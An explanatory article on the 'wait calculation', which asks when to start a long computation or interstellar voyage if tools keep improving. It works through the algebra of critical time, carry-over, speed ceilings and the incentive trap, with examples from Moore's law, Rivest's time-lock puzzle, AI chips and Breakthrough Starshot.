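# When to start work if future tools will be much faster

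## What is the wait calculation, and where does it come from?

The wait calculation finds the start date that finishes a job earliest when the tools for that job keep getting better. For example, a computation might need 40 months on the best computer a fixed budget buys today, while the speed the same budget buys doubles every 18 months. A team that buys and starts now finishes in 40 months. A team that waits 11 months to buy gets a computer about one and a half times as fast, runs the job in a little over 26 months, and finishes about 37 months from now, almost three months before the first team.

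Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore’s Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, set out this case in five pages that, according to their own footnote, took two days to write. They were astronomers at the University of Arizona, and they took their doubling time from Moore's law, the long-running trend in the computing power available at a given price. Their assumptions give these results for the 40-month job:

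| Months of waiting | Speed of the new computer (today = 1) | Months of computing | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 33.0 | 38.0 |
| 11 | 1.5 | 26.2 | 37.2 |
| 24 | 2.5 | 15.9 | 39.9 |
| 36 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 46.0 |

The best date is not a sharp one. Any wait between 5 and 18 months finishes the job by month 38, and even two idle years cost nothing compared with starting at once. (Gottbrath and colleagues write that a ten-month wait puts the team 5 months ahead; their own formula gives about 2.8.)

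Waiting a month delays the start by a month, but it also shortens the job, and longer jobs are shortened more. The first month of waiting takes about a month and a half off a 40-month run, so the run finishes sooner. It takes only about three weeks off a 20-month run, so a team with a 20-month job should start today. The break-even length, called the critical time, is 26 months. Waiting brings the result sooner only for jobs longer than that.

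The wait calculation depends on exponential improvement, or growth by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. Computers that double in speed every 18 months are four times as fast after three years and about a thousand times as fast after fifteen. A reader of Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar travel, reported from experience that a computation that took a full year on a $100,000 machine in 1982 would have taken less than two hours on his three-year-old $400 home computer.

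The pace of such growth can be stated as a doubling time or as a growth rate, g, the continuous rate at which speed rises. Dividing 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) by either one gives the other. A doubling time of 18 months corresponds to a g of 0.0385 a month, or just under 4%. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) makes the same conversion for the graphics chips that run AI models, whose price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, a g of 0.281 a year. (Because the growth compounds continuously, the gain over a full year is larger, about 32%.) The critical time is 1/g, which is 26 months for the astronomers' computers and about three and a half years for those chips.

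### From a tunnel to AI projects

The idea appeared in fiction long before anyone calculated it. Centauri Dreams' *A Radium Age Take on the ‘Wait Equation’* (2022) finds it in Bernhard Kellermann's *The Tunnel*, Germany's biggest bestseller of 1913. In the novel, crews dig under the Atlantic for 24 years, and two years later the first train crosses in 24 hours, compared with about a week by ocean liner. Hardly anyone wants to ride it, because aircraft have by then cut the trip between New York and Berlin to less than a day. Since a different technology overtook the tunnel, even a planner who had carefully charted progress in tunnelling would have made the same mistake. The relevant growth rate was that of the fastest way across the ocean, whatever the technology.

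A. E. van Vogt moved the problem into space in "Far Centaurus", a short story in the January 1944 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. A crew sleeps through a 500-year voyage to Alpha Centauri and finds its planets already full of people, who can fly there from Earth in three hours. (Don Wilcox had published a similar plot in 1940.) The story became the standard example among people who study starships. In Centauri Dreams' *Remembering ‘Far Centaurus’*, the spaceflight writer Gregory Matloff recalls an example from Robert Forward, who liked to plot human speed against time. If a ship left today on a thousand-year voyage, somebody might fly the same mission a century later in a hundred years. The later crew would arrive 800 years before the earlier one.

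Neither story gives a rule for when to leave. Gottbrath and colleagues had one for computers by December 1999, and Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, published one for starships, using a trip to Barnard's Star as the example. Under steady growth there is one best departure date, and a crew that leaves before or after it arrives later than it had to. Kennedy's full title includes both "wait calculation" and "incentive trap". In an incentive trap, each party delays because it expects a later starter to overtake it, so possibly nobody sets out. When readers of Centauri Dreams took the paper as advice to stay at home, Kennedy replied there that he was not defending the "Columbus fallacy", a reference to the joke that Columbus should have waited for the jet airliner. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, extended the analysis to probes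 fast enough for the speed of light to matter.

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI applied the calculation to AI. They asked how long it makes sense to train a large model if a rival who starts later will have better chips and methods. In January 2024, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School extended the idea to ordinary projects in *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, an essay published on One Useful Thing. He had spent years building teaching games and the software for them before AI systems could do much of the same from a written prompt. The Arizona paper is more than six years older than Kennedy's, though Mollick believed that the calculation began with Barnard's Star. More recently, *You should delay engineering heavy research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the reasoning to technical AI safety research, in the form of a New Year's resolution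 to take on no bigger project without a clear reason for doing it now.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

The Arizona astronomers have a fixed-goal problem. They want to finish a set amount of work, equal to 40 months of present-day computing, as early as possible.

Sevilla and colleagues start with an imaginary researcher who must deliver a trained model by a fixed deadline and wants to put as much computing into it as possible. Suppose the deadline is 40 months away and computers again double in speed every 18 months. Starting at once yields 40 months' worth of present-day computing. Starting after 14 months and running for the remaining 26 yields about 44.6 months' worth. The best wait is therefore 14 months under the fixed deadline, compared with 11 months when the goal is to complete 40 months' worth of present-day computing as soon as possible.

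The run lasts 26 months, one critical time, in both cases, which is probably why people confuse the two problems. But their best start dates respond differently when circumstances change. If the job turns out to be twice as big, the best start for a fixed goal is 18 months later, or one doubling time. Postponing a fixed deadline by ten years delays the best start by ten years. So a team with a fixed goal eventually starts, but one whose deadline keeps being postponed never has to. Sevilla and colleagues raise a related objection, that real researchers are often content to wait longer for a result. They answer that competition has much the same effect as a deadline, because in any given quarter the lab that used the most computing for its new model will be the one whose run was closest to the best length.

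People often want the most value from their work, rather than to finish a fixed job or meet a fixed date, and the value of a result depends on when it arrives. Suppose the 40-month computation is 40 separate one-month calculations, each useful as soon as it is done. The team that starts at once has its first result after a month, and until about month 32 it has more results than the team that waited 11 months. By month 40 its results have been in use for a combined 780 months, against roughly 620 for the late starters. Starting at once is therefore better for this team, even though waiting 11 months, the fixed-goal answer, finishes the whole set sooner.

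Commercial AI developers are in this kind of position. According to *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, they mostly weigh how much a model is still improving during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing it later. For projects at the other extreme, a few centuries either way hardly matter. Centauri Dreams cites ships that carry simple organisms to lifeless worlds and crews who never intend to report home, and concludes that the wait calculation loses its force for such missions.

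### What the simple calculation assumes

The sums above are reliable only as far as five assumptions hold.

1. The planner knows how much work there is. A planner who mistakes a 60-month computation for a 20-month one starts at once and finishes after 60 months, when a wait of 22 months would have finished it in 48. For a journey the distance settles the matter. Research is much harder to size: Mollick has published some papers within a year or two of starting, and one that he began in 2006 came out at the end of 2016.

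2. The tools improve at a known rate, whether or not this job starts. If progress stops on the day the 40-month team begins its wait, and the team sits out its 11 months regardless, it finishes in month 51. It has risked 11 months to gain less than three. The other half of the assumption fails when too many people wait. The owner of the $400 computer pointed out that waiting works for him only because he does not make the hardware, and that if every buyer held off, the sales that pay for faster machines would collapse. One observatory can safely ignore this. Humanity as a whole, deciding whether to build starships, cannot.

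3. Work begun on old tools cannot move to new ones. In other words, there is no carry-over. Starships fit this well, since, as Kennedy (2013) notes, the technology of the voyagers stays as it was on the day they left. Many other jobs do not fit. If the 40-month computation could always run on the newest machine at no extra cost, a team that started today would finish in about 24 months, far ahead of any team that waited. A reader of Mollick's essay made this objection about AI projects, which can switch to a new model when it appears and bring along their data, their tests and their understanding of the problem. The reader's advice was to be ready to adopt progress rather than to wait for it.

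4. Finishing later than planned does no harm beyond the delay. The arithmetic treats a month of slippage as a month and nothing worse. Long projects also need people to go on paying for them, though. The engineer Jeff Greason, whom Centauri Dreams cites, thinks it would be easier to produce a 20-year mission to the nearest star than to work out how to fund one of 200 years. A plan to begin later has the same weakness, because the people who are supposed to begin may by then want something else.

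5. The result is equally good whoever produces it. For a number this is true: a correct value is correct from any machine. Colonists racing for a planet would disagree, since only the first arrivals can count on a return from it. And some of what a project yields stays with the people who did it. Mollick writes that without his years of building games he could never have got an AI system to help him make one, and he warns of a "learning trap" for people who put off whatever a machine will eventually do for them.

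## When does waiting finish a long computation sooner?

If tools improve steadily, the answer depends on the critical time. Gottbrath and colleagues derived it in a half-joking paper that calls waiting "slacking", but the algebra is sound and short enough to follow in full.

### The best start date

Call the length of the job on today's computer N months, and the wait s months. After s months the same money buys a computer 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the run takes N·2^(−s/18) months. Adding the wait gives:

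finish time = s + N·2^(−s/18)

Gottbrath and colleagues first work out how long a team can wait and still tie with a team that started at once and finished in month N. Setting the finish time equal to N and rearranging gives:

N = s / (1 − 2^(−s/18))

For a job that would take 100 months if started now, the break-even wait is almost 98 months. A team that waited that long could buy a computer 43 times as fast, run the job in ten weeks, and finish at the same time as if it had started immediately.

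The critical time comes out of the same equation. As s shrinks towards zero, the right-hand side falls, but only as far as 18/ln 2, which is 26.0. A shorter job therefore has no break-even wait at all, however brief. (A month of progress takes about 3.85% off the run, and 3.85% of 26 months is one month.)

To find the best wait, Gottbrath and colleagues look for the point at which waiting slightly longer would add exactly as much time as it saves. They differentiate the finish time with respect to s and set the result to zero, which gives:

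N·2^(−s/18) = 18/ln 2

The left-hand side is the length of the run on the day it starts, so the team should start on the day the job would take 26 months. Because N does not appear on the right, this run length is the same for every job above the critical time, whatever its size. A planner deciding whether to wait another month needs to know only how long the job would take if it started now. After 35 months of progress, a 100-month job has become a 26-month job, and the planner should treat it like any other 26-month job.

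Solving for s gives the best wait, and adding the 26-month run gives the finish:

best wait = critical time × ln(N / critical time)

finish time = critical time × (1 + ln(N / critical time))

For N = 40, the formulas reproduce the earlier result of waiting 11.2 months and finishing in month 37.2. For N = 100, the team waits 35 months, buys a computer 3.9 times as fast, and finishes in month 61, 39 months sooner than if it had started at once. The gain is much larger for very long jobs. A computation that would take 1,000 months (83 years) on today's computer ends in month 121 if the team waits just under eight years.

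For jobs shorter than the critical time, the formula gives a negative wait, which means the best start date has passed and the team should start today. A sample program for Frink, a programming language, does this calculation for any doubling time. Its author sensibly advises optimising the algorithm before deciding to wait. A team that halves the work through better programming may bring its job below the critical time.

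### When the forecast is wrong

A team that waits is betting on progress that has not happened yet. Suppose the 100-month team settles down to its 35-month wait and computers stop improving that same day. It then buys a computer no faster than today's and finishes in month 135 instead of month 100. Less drastic errors cost less, as these finish times show:

| What happens to computer speed | 40-month job after an 11.2-month wait | 100-month job after a 35-month wait |
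|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 18 months, as forecast | 37.2 | 61.0 |
| Doubles every 3 years | 43.4 | 86.0 |
| Doubles every 8 years | 48.1 | 112.7 |
| Stops improving | 51.2 | 135.0 |

Waiting is much safer for the longer job. If progress runs at half the forecast rate, the 100-month team still finishes 14 months sooner by waiting, while the 40-month team finishes more than three months later. The teams might instead expect progress either to continue as forecast or to stop at once. If they must choose today between the full wait and no wait, and want the earliest finish on average, the 40-month team should start now if it puts the chance of a stop above one in five. The 100-month team should wait unless it thinks a stop is more likely than not.

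For the 100-month job, a three-year doubling time shortens the best wait only slightly, from 35 months to 34. Faster progress increases the benefit of waiting, but it also makes fast computers available sooner, and the two effects partly cancel. The formula implies that no growth rate justifies waiting longer than 1/e, or about 37%, of the time the job would take today. Waiting five years for better computers before starting a ten-year job is therefore a mistake, at least if progress is steady and the aim is to finish as early as possible.

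A team can limit its losses by monitoring how fast computers are improving. If the 100-month team sees after six months that computers are no faster, it can start then and finish in month 106. It has to track the growth rate as well as the current speed, because a team that waits for its run to shrink to 26 months will wait forever if progress stops before then. Slower growth means a longer critical time, so a team that lowers its estimate of the growth rate should be more willing to start.

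### When the work can move to new machines

So far we have assumed that the team buys one computer and keeps it until the job is done. Now suppose the team can always run the job on the newest computer, with no extra charge for new machines and no time or progress lost in moving the job. Gottbrath and colleagues did not consider this case. The calculation below extends theirs and is not a published result.

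With g = 0.0385 a month, the speed in month t is e^(gt), and the work done by month T is (e^(gT) − 1)/g. Setting this equal to N and solving for T gives:

finish time = (1/g) × ln(1 + gN)

A team that starts today and upgrades along the way finishes the 40-month job in 24 months and the 100-month job in 41. That is 13 and 20 months sooner, respectively, than if it had waited for the best time to buy a single computer. Even a 20-month job, too short for waiting to help, ends in month 15. Upgrading removes the critical time because the new computer does not have to repeat the old one's work. On a very long job, the team that upgrades finishes at about the time the waiting team buys its computer. For the 1,000-month job, both happen in month 95.

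Upgrading once a year is nearly as good as upgrading continually. It finishes the 40-month job in month 28 and the 100-month job in month 46.

The answer depends on the assumption about cost. Suppose a team has a fixed sum, enough for one computer, and a 40-month job that can be divided between machines. If it spends half the money today and half after 12 months, and runs both computers until the job is done, it will finish in month 38.3. That is a month later than if it had spent everything in month 11. No way of splitting the money beats spending it all in month 11, because a dollar spent then does more work by the finish than a dollar spent at any other time. Selling the old computer doesn't help, since a buyer will pay only what the same speed now costs new. Carry-over on its own therefore doesn't change the 1999 answer for a team with a fixed sum. Starting at once finishes the job sooner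 when somebody else pays for the improvement, for instance when the team rents its computing and the provider keeps replacing the machines at the same monthly price.

A team that can afford a second computer at the original price can start now on the first, switch to the second in month 16 or 17, and finish the 40-month job in month 29. If the job can be divided between two computers, buying both today finishes it in 20 months.

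Some jobs cannot be divided among computers. Ron Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, designed one in 1999 to keep a time capsule shut for 35 years. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) describes how the solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a certain very large number, and then repeats these steps on the remainder. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* puts the number of squarings at roughly 80 trillion. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. Rivest had a shortcut because he knew the large number's two prime factors. For everyone else, carry-over is perfect, because a solver who changes computers only has to copy the latest result.

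Rivest set the puzzle's length assuming that a solver would move to the next fastest computer every year. He expected chips to become about 13 times as fast by 2012, with clock rates of about 10 GHz, and another five times as fast by 2034 (The Register, 2019). *This MIT puzzle was believed to be unsolvable for 35 years* (2019) quotes him as saying at the time, "Most of the work will really be done in the last few years". If speed had grown smoothly between his dates, a solver who kept the 1999 computer would have needed about 770 years. One who upgraded every year would have finished in 35 years and done more than nine tenths of the squarings after 2012. Someone who did nothing until 2012 and then upgraded every year would have finished less than a year later than that. So when work carries over to new computers, starting at once gives the earliest finish, but it saves very little time if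 speeds rise rapidly for decades.

### A single jump in speed

The puzzle went unsolved for 20 years. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved it in April 2019 using software that ran for three years and three months. Less than four weeks later, a second team, Cryptophage, solved it after two months of computing. The team used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rewire for one task, so its computation ran about 20 times as fast as Fabrot's.

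A smooth growth rate is no use for describing a change like that. Suppose instead that nothing improves until a computer k times as fast arrives in J months. A team that waits for it finishes in month J + N/k, which beats starting at once and staying with the old computer whenever:

J < N × (1 − 1/k)

Fabrot's computation took 39 months, so if hardware became twenty times faster, the longest worthwhile wait would be 37 months. If he had known in early 2016 that he could have such hardware in 37 months, he could have waited for it, computed for two months and finished on the same day.

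There is no critical time in this case either, and waiting can make sense even for short jobs. If a computer twice as fast goes on sale in two months, a team with a 6-month job should wait for it and finish in five months, though under steady improvement the team should never wait. Timing also matters far more with a jump. A team that misses the best start under steady growth by a few months loses almost nothing, but a team that buys the day before a jump gains nothing from having waited. Planners should therefore want firmer evidence, such as a product with a delivery date, before waiting for a jump.

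If the work carries over, the team should still start now and switch when the new computer arrives, provided the early computing is cheap. Suppose a computer twice as fast arrives after 10 months. A 40-month job then ends in month 25 if the team starts now and switches, and in month 30 if it waits. When the new computer arrives after J months and is k times as fast, the early work saves J/k months, so larger speedups make early work less valuable. With a twentyfold speedup, a year of early work brings the finish forward by about 18 days.

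### How fast do ordinary computers improve now?

In the 1990s, a scientist planning a long computation could reasonably guess that processor speed would double every 18 months, but that is no longer a reasonable guess for ordinary processors. Their speed grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 and has grown by 9% a year since 2015, which means it now doubles about every eight years (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, *Computer Architecture*, 2025, chapter 1).

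The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) also finds a slowdown, using results from the same family of tests, the SPEC integer benchmarks. The blog fits a separate growth rate to each version of the benchmark, from 26.2% a year for the version of 1992 down to 10.5% for that of 2017. Each growth rate implies a critical time:

| Measure | Growth per year | Critical time |
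|---|---|---|
| Gottbrath and colleagues' assumption | 59% | 26 months |
| Hennessy and colleagues, 1986–2003 | 52% | 29 months |
| The Shape of Code, 1995 benchmark | 25.9% | 52 months |
| Hennessy and colleagues, 2003–2011 | 23% | 58 months |
| The Shape of Code, 2017 benchmark | 10.5% | 10 years |
| Hennessy and colleagues, since 2015 | 9% | 11.6 years |

At the latest rates, both the 40-month and the 100-month job should start today, and only a computation that would take more than ten years should wait.

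The two sources disagree about the 1990s, probably because The Shape of Code follows typical desktop computers while Hennessy and colleagues chart leading processors. In the Arizona example, the 40-month job should start after a wait of nine to ten months if speed grows 52% a year, but it should have started at once, even in 1999, if speed grows 25.9% a year. Neither source measures speed per dollar, which a team with a fixed budget needs to know, so they do not settle whether the astronomers were right about their own decade.

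Estimates of recent growth can also change considerably. Florida State University's *Concepts Introduced in Chapter 1*, a set of course slides, reproduces the chart from the textbook's previous edition, in which growth since 2015 was only 3.5% a year. That rate implies a critical time of 29 years, compared with 11.6 years for the rate in the new edition. The older figure was based on only a few years of data, and according to the caption, there were still too few results from the 2017 benchmark to plot. A planner who needs the current growth rate will usually also have only a few years of data to measure it by.

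The slowdown came when engineers could no longer run chips faster without overheating them. For decades they had been able to shrink transistors and run them faster without using more power. The Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law*, by Ian Fisk, who helps run scientific computing at the Flatiron Institute, dates the end of these easy gains to 2005, when clock speeds levelled off. The fastest chips in the textbook's chart, which runs into the 2020s, peak at about 5 GHz, half of what Rivest expected by 2012. Fisk recalls that computing centres used to retire machines after three years because new ones might be four times as fast for the same power. Manufacturers now often sell machines with five years of support.

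Since then much of the improvement has come from putting more processors on each chip, which helps a computation that divides neatly much more than one that has to run in sequence, like Rivest's puzzle. Hennessy and colleagues illustrate the cases in between with Amdahl's law, which implies that if 10% of a task must run in sequence, adding processors can never make it more than ten times as fast. A team should use the rate at which its own program speeds up, which may be well below the rate for the chip.

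AI chips are still improving at roughly the old pace. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys rose by 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the critical time is about 30 months, with a range of 24 to 39 months. The estimate uses manufacturers' peak figures, so real programs may gain more or less.

Progress in these chips is also uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In mid-2024, a team with a 40-month job would have estimated a critical time of 17 years from the previous year and a half of progress, and started at once. If it had instead waited 14 or 15 months and bought the same mix of chips as everyone else, it would have finished about eight months sooner.

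## When should a starship leave?

Barnard's Star is six light years away. A ship flying at 150 km/s, about ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe at Pluto, would take 12,000 years to get there. In the passages that Centauri Dreams quotes from Kennedy's 2006 paper on this trip, the speed that ships can reach doubles every 100 years. The algebra is the same as for computers, with a voyage in place of a run. After a wait of t years:

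arrival = t + 12,000 / 2^(t/100)

| Years of waiting | Years of travel | Arrival (years from now) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 400 | 750 | 1,150 |
| 500 | 375 | 875 |
| 638 | 144 | 782 |
| 700 | 94 | 794 |
| 800 | 47 | 847 |

A crew that leaves in year 638 overtakes the crew that left in year 500 and arrives 93 years before it. A crew that leaves in year 800 flies three times as fast as the crew that left in 638, but arrives 65 years after it.

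Kennedy concluded that a crew that leaves at the best date will find the planet empty and can expect others to follow. A civilisation with several ships could spread out their departures, so that each crew either finds earlier settlers at the planet or is followed by a ship with newer technology. Kennedy also writes that if a crew that left too early or too late finds the planet empty, it will know that growth has slowed or stopped. That doesn't necessarily follow, because the planet would also be empty if everyone at home were still waiting.

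### Why the published figures differ

Accounts of Kennedy's result give totals of 780, 790, 712 and 1,111 years for the same star. Most of the differences come from the starting speed and from what is supposed to be growing:

| Starting speed | Assumed growth | Wait | Voyage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 km/s | Speed doubles every 100 years; voyage must take 100 years | 690 | 100 | 790 |
| 150 km/s | Power grows 1.4% a year | 635 | 145 | 780 |
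| 15 km/s | Power grows 1.4% a year | 967 | 144 | 1,111 |
| 15 km/s | Power grows 2% a year | 716 | 100 | 816 |
| 15 km/s | Speed grows 1.4% a year | 534 | 72 | 606 |

The 790-year figure that Centauri Dreams quotes is how long to wait until the trip takes only a century, not the minimum. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* quotes the minimum from the same paper as a wait of about 635 years and a journey of 145, "if growth continues at about 1.4% per annum".

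The 1.4% is the annual growth in available power, as Kennedy explained in 2013. Because a ship's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, speed grows only half as fast as power, so it doubles in about 100 years rather than 50. Kennedy's 2013 paper also started from 15 km/s. A tenfold increase in speed takes 3.3 doublings, or about 330 years, which is why the total rose to 1,111.

The figure of 712 years comes from Heller, who attributes it to speed growing 1.4% a year from the speed of New Horizons. Those assumptions give about 600 years, as the last row shows. If power grows 1.4% a year instead, from the same starting speed, the result is about 1,100 years. Neither calculation gives 712, so it is best not to use that figure.

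With a 100-year doubling time, the best voyage always lasts one critical time, or 144 years. Appell (2020), in the blog post *Q*, found the same voyage length for Proxima Centauri, after a wait of 852 years. But Appell took his growth rate from two speeds, 27 m/s in 1800 and 24,000 m/s in 2010, which imply a doubling every 21 years, not every 100. With a 21-year doubling time, the wait is 230 years and the voyage 31. The error adds more than seven centuries to the combined wait and voyage, and it is easy to miss because a 144-year voyage at 3% of light speed sounds reasonable.

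### Two centuries of speed records

René Heller, an astrophysicist at the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research, thought a doubling time of 100 years was far too long. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* he estimated the growth rate from 211 years of speed records. His series runs from Richard Trevithick's steam locomotive in 1804, at about 4 km/h (roughly 1 m/s), to Voyager 1 in 2015, leaving the solar system at 17 km/s. A 17,000-fold increase is about 14 doublings, so speed doubled every 15 years, or grew by 4.72% a year. The critical time, which Heller calls the "incentive travel time", is then 21.6 years.

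His main example is a star that a ship could reach in 100 years if it left now. (Reaching Alpha Centauri in that time would require 4.3% of light speed, which nobody can yet achieve.) Waiting 33 years cuts the voyage to just under 22, so the ship arrives 55 years from now instead of 100. A ship that can already reach its target within about 22 years should leave at once.

The critical travel time corresponds to a different speed for each star. Alpha Centauri is 4.3 light years away, so reaching it in 21.6 years requires traveling at about a fifth of the speed of light. After a small correction for relativity, Heller puts the threshold at 19.6%. Humanity should launch a probe as soon as it can build one that fast, and this threshold doesn't depend on the speed of today's ships.

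Heller notes that this agrees with the 20% planned by Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push tiny probes to Alpha Centauri with lasers. The agreement is weak evidence for either number, because Starshot aimed for a trip of about 20 years and Heller's critical time happens to be about as long. The threshold would be 30% of light speed with a doubling time of 10 years, 15% with 20 years, and only 3% with Kennedy's 100 years.

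More distant stars justify longer waits. Suppose probes can already travel at Starshot's 20% of light speed, and the energy given to each probe keeps growing at its historical rate. Heller finds that a probe to Sirius, 8.6 light years away, would arrive soonest if it left 13 years later, at 36% of light speed. For 70 Ophiuchi, 16.6 light years away, the best wait is 25 years, for a speed of 57%. That probe would arrive after about 54 years, including the wait, while one launched immediately at 20% would take 83. For each of the ten nearby systems on his list, the shortest combined wait and travel time is about 55 years or less, so if Starshot were flying within 45 years, probes could reach all ten within a century.

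These dates are for the earliest arrival, but a probe that arrives sooner may see less. Millis (2010), in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, calculates that a probe passing a star at 6% of light speed stays within one Earth–Sun distance of it for less than five hours. At 20%, it would stay that close for about 80 minutes. Millis therefore assumes a probe that brakes at its destination, though braking takes far more energy. A planner who wants good pictures might choose a slower ship even when a faster one is ready.

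### What a speed limit does to the case for waiting

A probe's speed cannot keep doubling forever because it cannot exceed the speed of light. Heller therefore assumes that the probe's kinetic energy grows steadily, rather than its speed. Quadrupling the energy doubles the speed of a slow probe but hardly changes the speed of one already close to the speed of light.

Accounting for the light-speed limit means that crews should leave earlier, on slower ships. The difference is tiny for a 100-year trip to Alpha Centauri, where the best wait falls from 33.1 years to 32.8, but large for distant stars. Under the simple formula, every voyage lasts 21.6 years, so reaching any star more than 21.6 light years away would require a ship faster than light. For 70 Ophiuchi, the formula gives a ship speed of 77% of light speed, compared with 57% when the limit is included.

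Growth in speed slows as ships approach the speed of light. Under Heller's energy assumption, speed grows at a continuous rate of 4.6% a year for slow ships, 3.7% at half the speed of light and 1.2% at nine tenths. The critical time therefore rises from 21.6 years to 27 and then to 82. A 50-year voyage is worth postponing while ships are slow, but not once they reach nine tenths of the speed of light.

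The same holds for any tool with a maximum speed. If a tool already works at 80% of that speed, better versions can shorten the job by at most a fifth, so waiting longer than that would delay the finish, however quickly the tool improves. The planner should therefore estimate how much time better tools could still save.

This can be calculated exactly for one simple kind of ceiling. Suppose a voyage takes 100 years now and no ship will ever do it in less than 50, while the other 50 years shrink by half every 15 years. The planner compares only this removable part with the critical time, and leaves when it has fallen to 21.6 years, which happens after 18 years. The voyage then takes about 72 years and the ship arrives in year 90, ten years sooner than if it had left at once. Without a ceiling, the planner would wait 33 years and the ship would arrive 45 years sooner than if it had left at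 once. With the ceiling, the crew leaves on a ship that flies at 70% of the highest speed ships can reach.

If speed instead doubles over the next 15 years and then stops improving, the crew should wait 15 years and arrive in year 65. A planner who didn't know that progress would stop and waited the full 33 years would arrive in year 83.

In practice, speeds may level off far below the speed of light. One reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) argued that transport speeds follow a series of overlapping S-shaped curves, one for each technology, which improves quickly and then levels off. The reader placed chemical rockets near the top of their curve. If so, waiting for better chemical rockets would gain little. Waiting for the next kind of engine may still be worthwhile, but only if somebody develops it.

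### Who builds the slower ships?

The wait calculation assumes that ships get faster whether or not anyone sets out. But if every potential builder waits, nobody designs the engines or flies the tests that would make ships faster.

Kennedy's incentive trap comes from the fear of being overtaken. Millis calls a similar idea "incessant obsolescence". Builders may also hold back because they would pay for the slower ships, while everybody would benefit from the lessons. Knowing the best departure date can remove the fear of being overtaken, but the slower ships would still need funding.

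Suppose two space agencies can each reach a star in 100 years with their current ships. Speed doubles every 15 years, but only while at least one agency keeps building and flying test ships. If either does this work, both can leave in year 33 and arrive in year 55, so each would prefer the other to pay for it. If neither does, their ships will be no faster in year 33, and a crew that leaves then will arrive in year 133. In this example, delaying the voyage helps only if development continues in the meantime.

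This problem is less serious if someone else wants the same technology. The Centauri Dreams reader who compared his old and new computers gave two examples. Engineers might make a good solar sail out of carbon nanotube wires that other industries had developed. But no other industry wants an Orion drive, which pushes a ship by exploding nuclear bombs behind it, so starship builders would have to develop it themselves.

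Breakthrough Starshot involves both sorts of technology. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* describes its plan to fire 100 gigawatts of laser light at sails attached to probes about as heavy as a paperclip. Kelvin Long, a physicist who joined the project early, estimates that the price of laser power must fall from $100 a watt to between 1 and 5 cents. That would reduce the cost of 100 gigawatts from $10 trillion to $1 billion to $5 billion. Mason Peck, an engineer at Cornell, is optimistic that the price will fall over time, somewhat as it did for transistors. Since lasers have many other uses, waiting for cheaper ones seems reasonable.

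The sail has to be four metres wide, weigh one gram and survive an acceleration 40,000 times that of gravity at the Earth's surface. Engineers have assembled the leading material in pieces a few millimetres across, but not yet metres across. It is hard to think of anyone else who would want such a sail, so a sensible planner would start on it now and put off buying the lasers.

Yuri Milner, the investor behind Starshot, pledged $100 million in 2016, but according to Scientific American, most of it seems never to have arrived. Philip Lubin, whose work inspired the design, says his group received less than $200,000 over eight years. The project's director says it is on hold, and Long thinks a launch might be 30 or 40 years away. Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success Part I* (2026) disputes that the project failed. It says the first phase identified possible show-stoppers and found out whether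 credible solutions exist, as intended, before the project paused in 2024 to restructure and look for broader support.

Whichever account is fairer, the pause matters a great deal for the forecast. On Heller's chart, a Starshot probe launched in 2040 would be about a thousand times faster than the historical trend for that year. The trend doesn't reach 20% of light speed until 2191, so about 150 years of waiting depend on whether people continue Starshot.

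### Is a best date a reason to go?

Kennedy's answer to the trap is that there is a best date to leave, when a crew knows that no later ship will beat it. Under steady growth, that date doesn't recede as people approach it: after a century of waiting, 538 of the original 638 years remain, and the generation alive in year 638 has good reason to go. Steady growth therefore doesn't lead to the outcome that one reader of Centauri Dreams feared, in which every generation expects the next to have a better way of reaching the stars and "we won't go anywhere".

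By the same calculation, though, anyone alive now should stay at home for six centuries. Another reader pointed out that postponing a voyage until after your own death in practice means deciding to do nothing, because later generations will decide for themselves.

The best departure date also depends on the growth rate, but uncertainty about that rate is not a general argument for leaving early. Kennedy argues that it is irrational to wait for fear of being overtaken, since leaving earlier may turn out better if growth rates change. This is true for some changes. If speed stops improving after 300 years, the trip to Barnard's Star takes 1,500 years from then on. A crew that leaves in year 300 arrives in year 1,800, while one that keeps to the original date of year 638 arrives in year 2,138. Faster growth also makes the best date earlier, because good ships become available sooner. But a moderate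 slowdown makes it later. If speed doubles every 200 years instead of every 100, the best wait rises from 638 years to about 1,076.

In *The Wait Calculation*, Kennedy (2013) adds that growth might accelerate, which would strengthen the trap because each year of waiting would then save more than the last. He still concludes that Project Icarus, a starship design effort, should set aside its robotic probe and develop a crewed colonising mission "from now". This can be reconciled with a wait of many centuries if development has to begin long before departure, although the equation does not account for development.

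### Does average growth already include breakthroughs?

Kennedy thinks it would be a mistake for a crew to hold out for a revolutionary engine. In the paragraph that Centauri Dreams quotes, he treats overall growth as the sum of many connected sectors, so a discovery in one of them is unlikely to change the total much. The average growth rate already includes the effect of new inventions, so counting on an extra one would count it twice.

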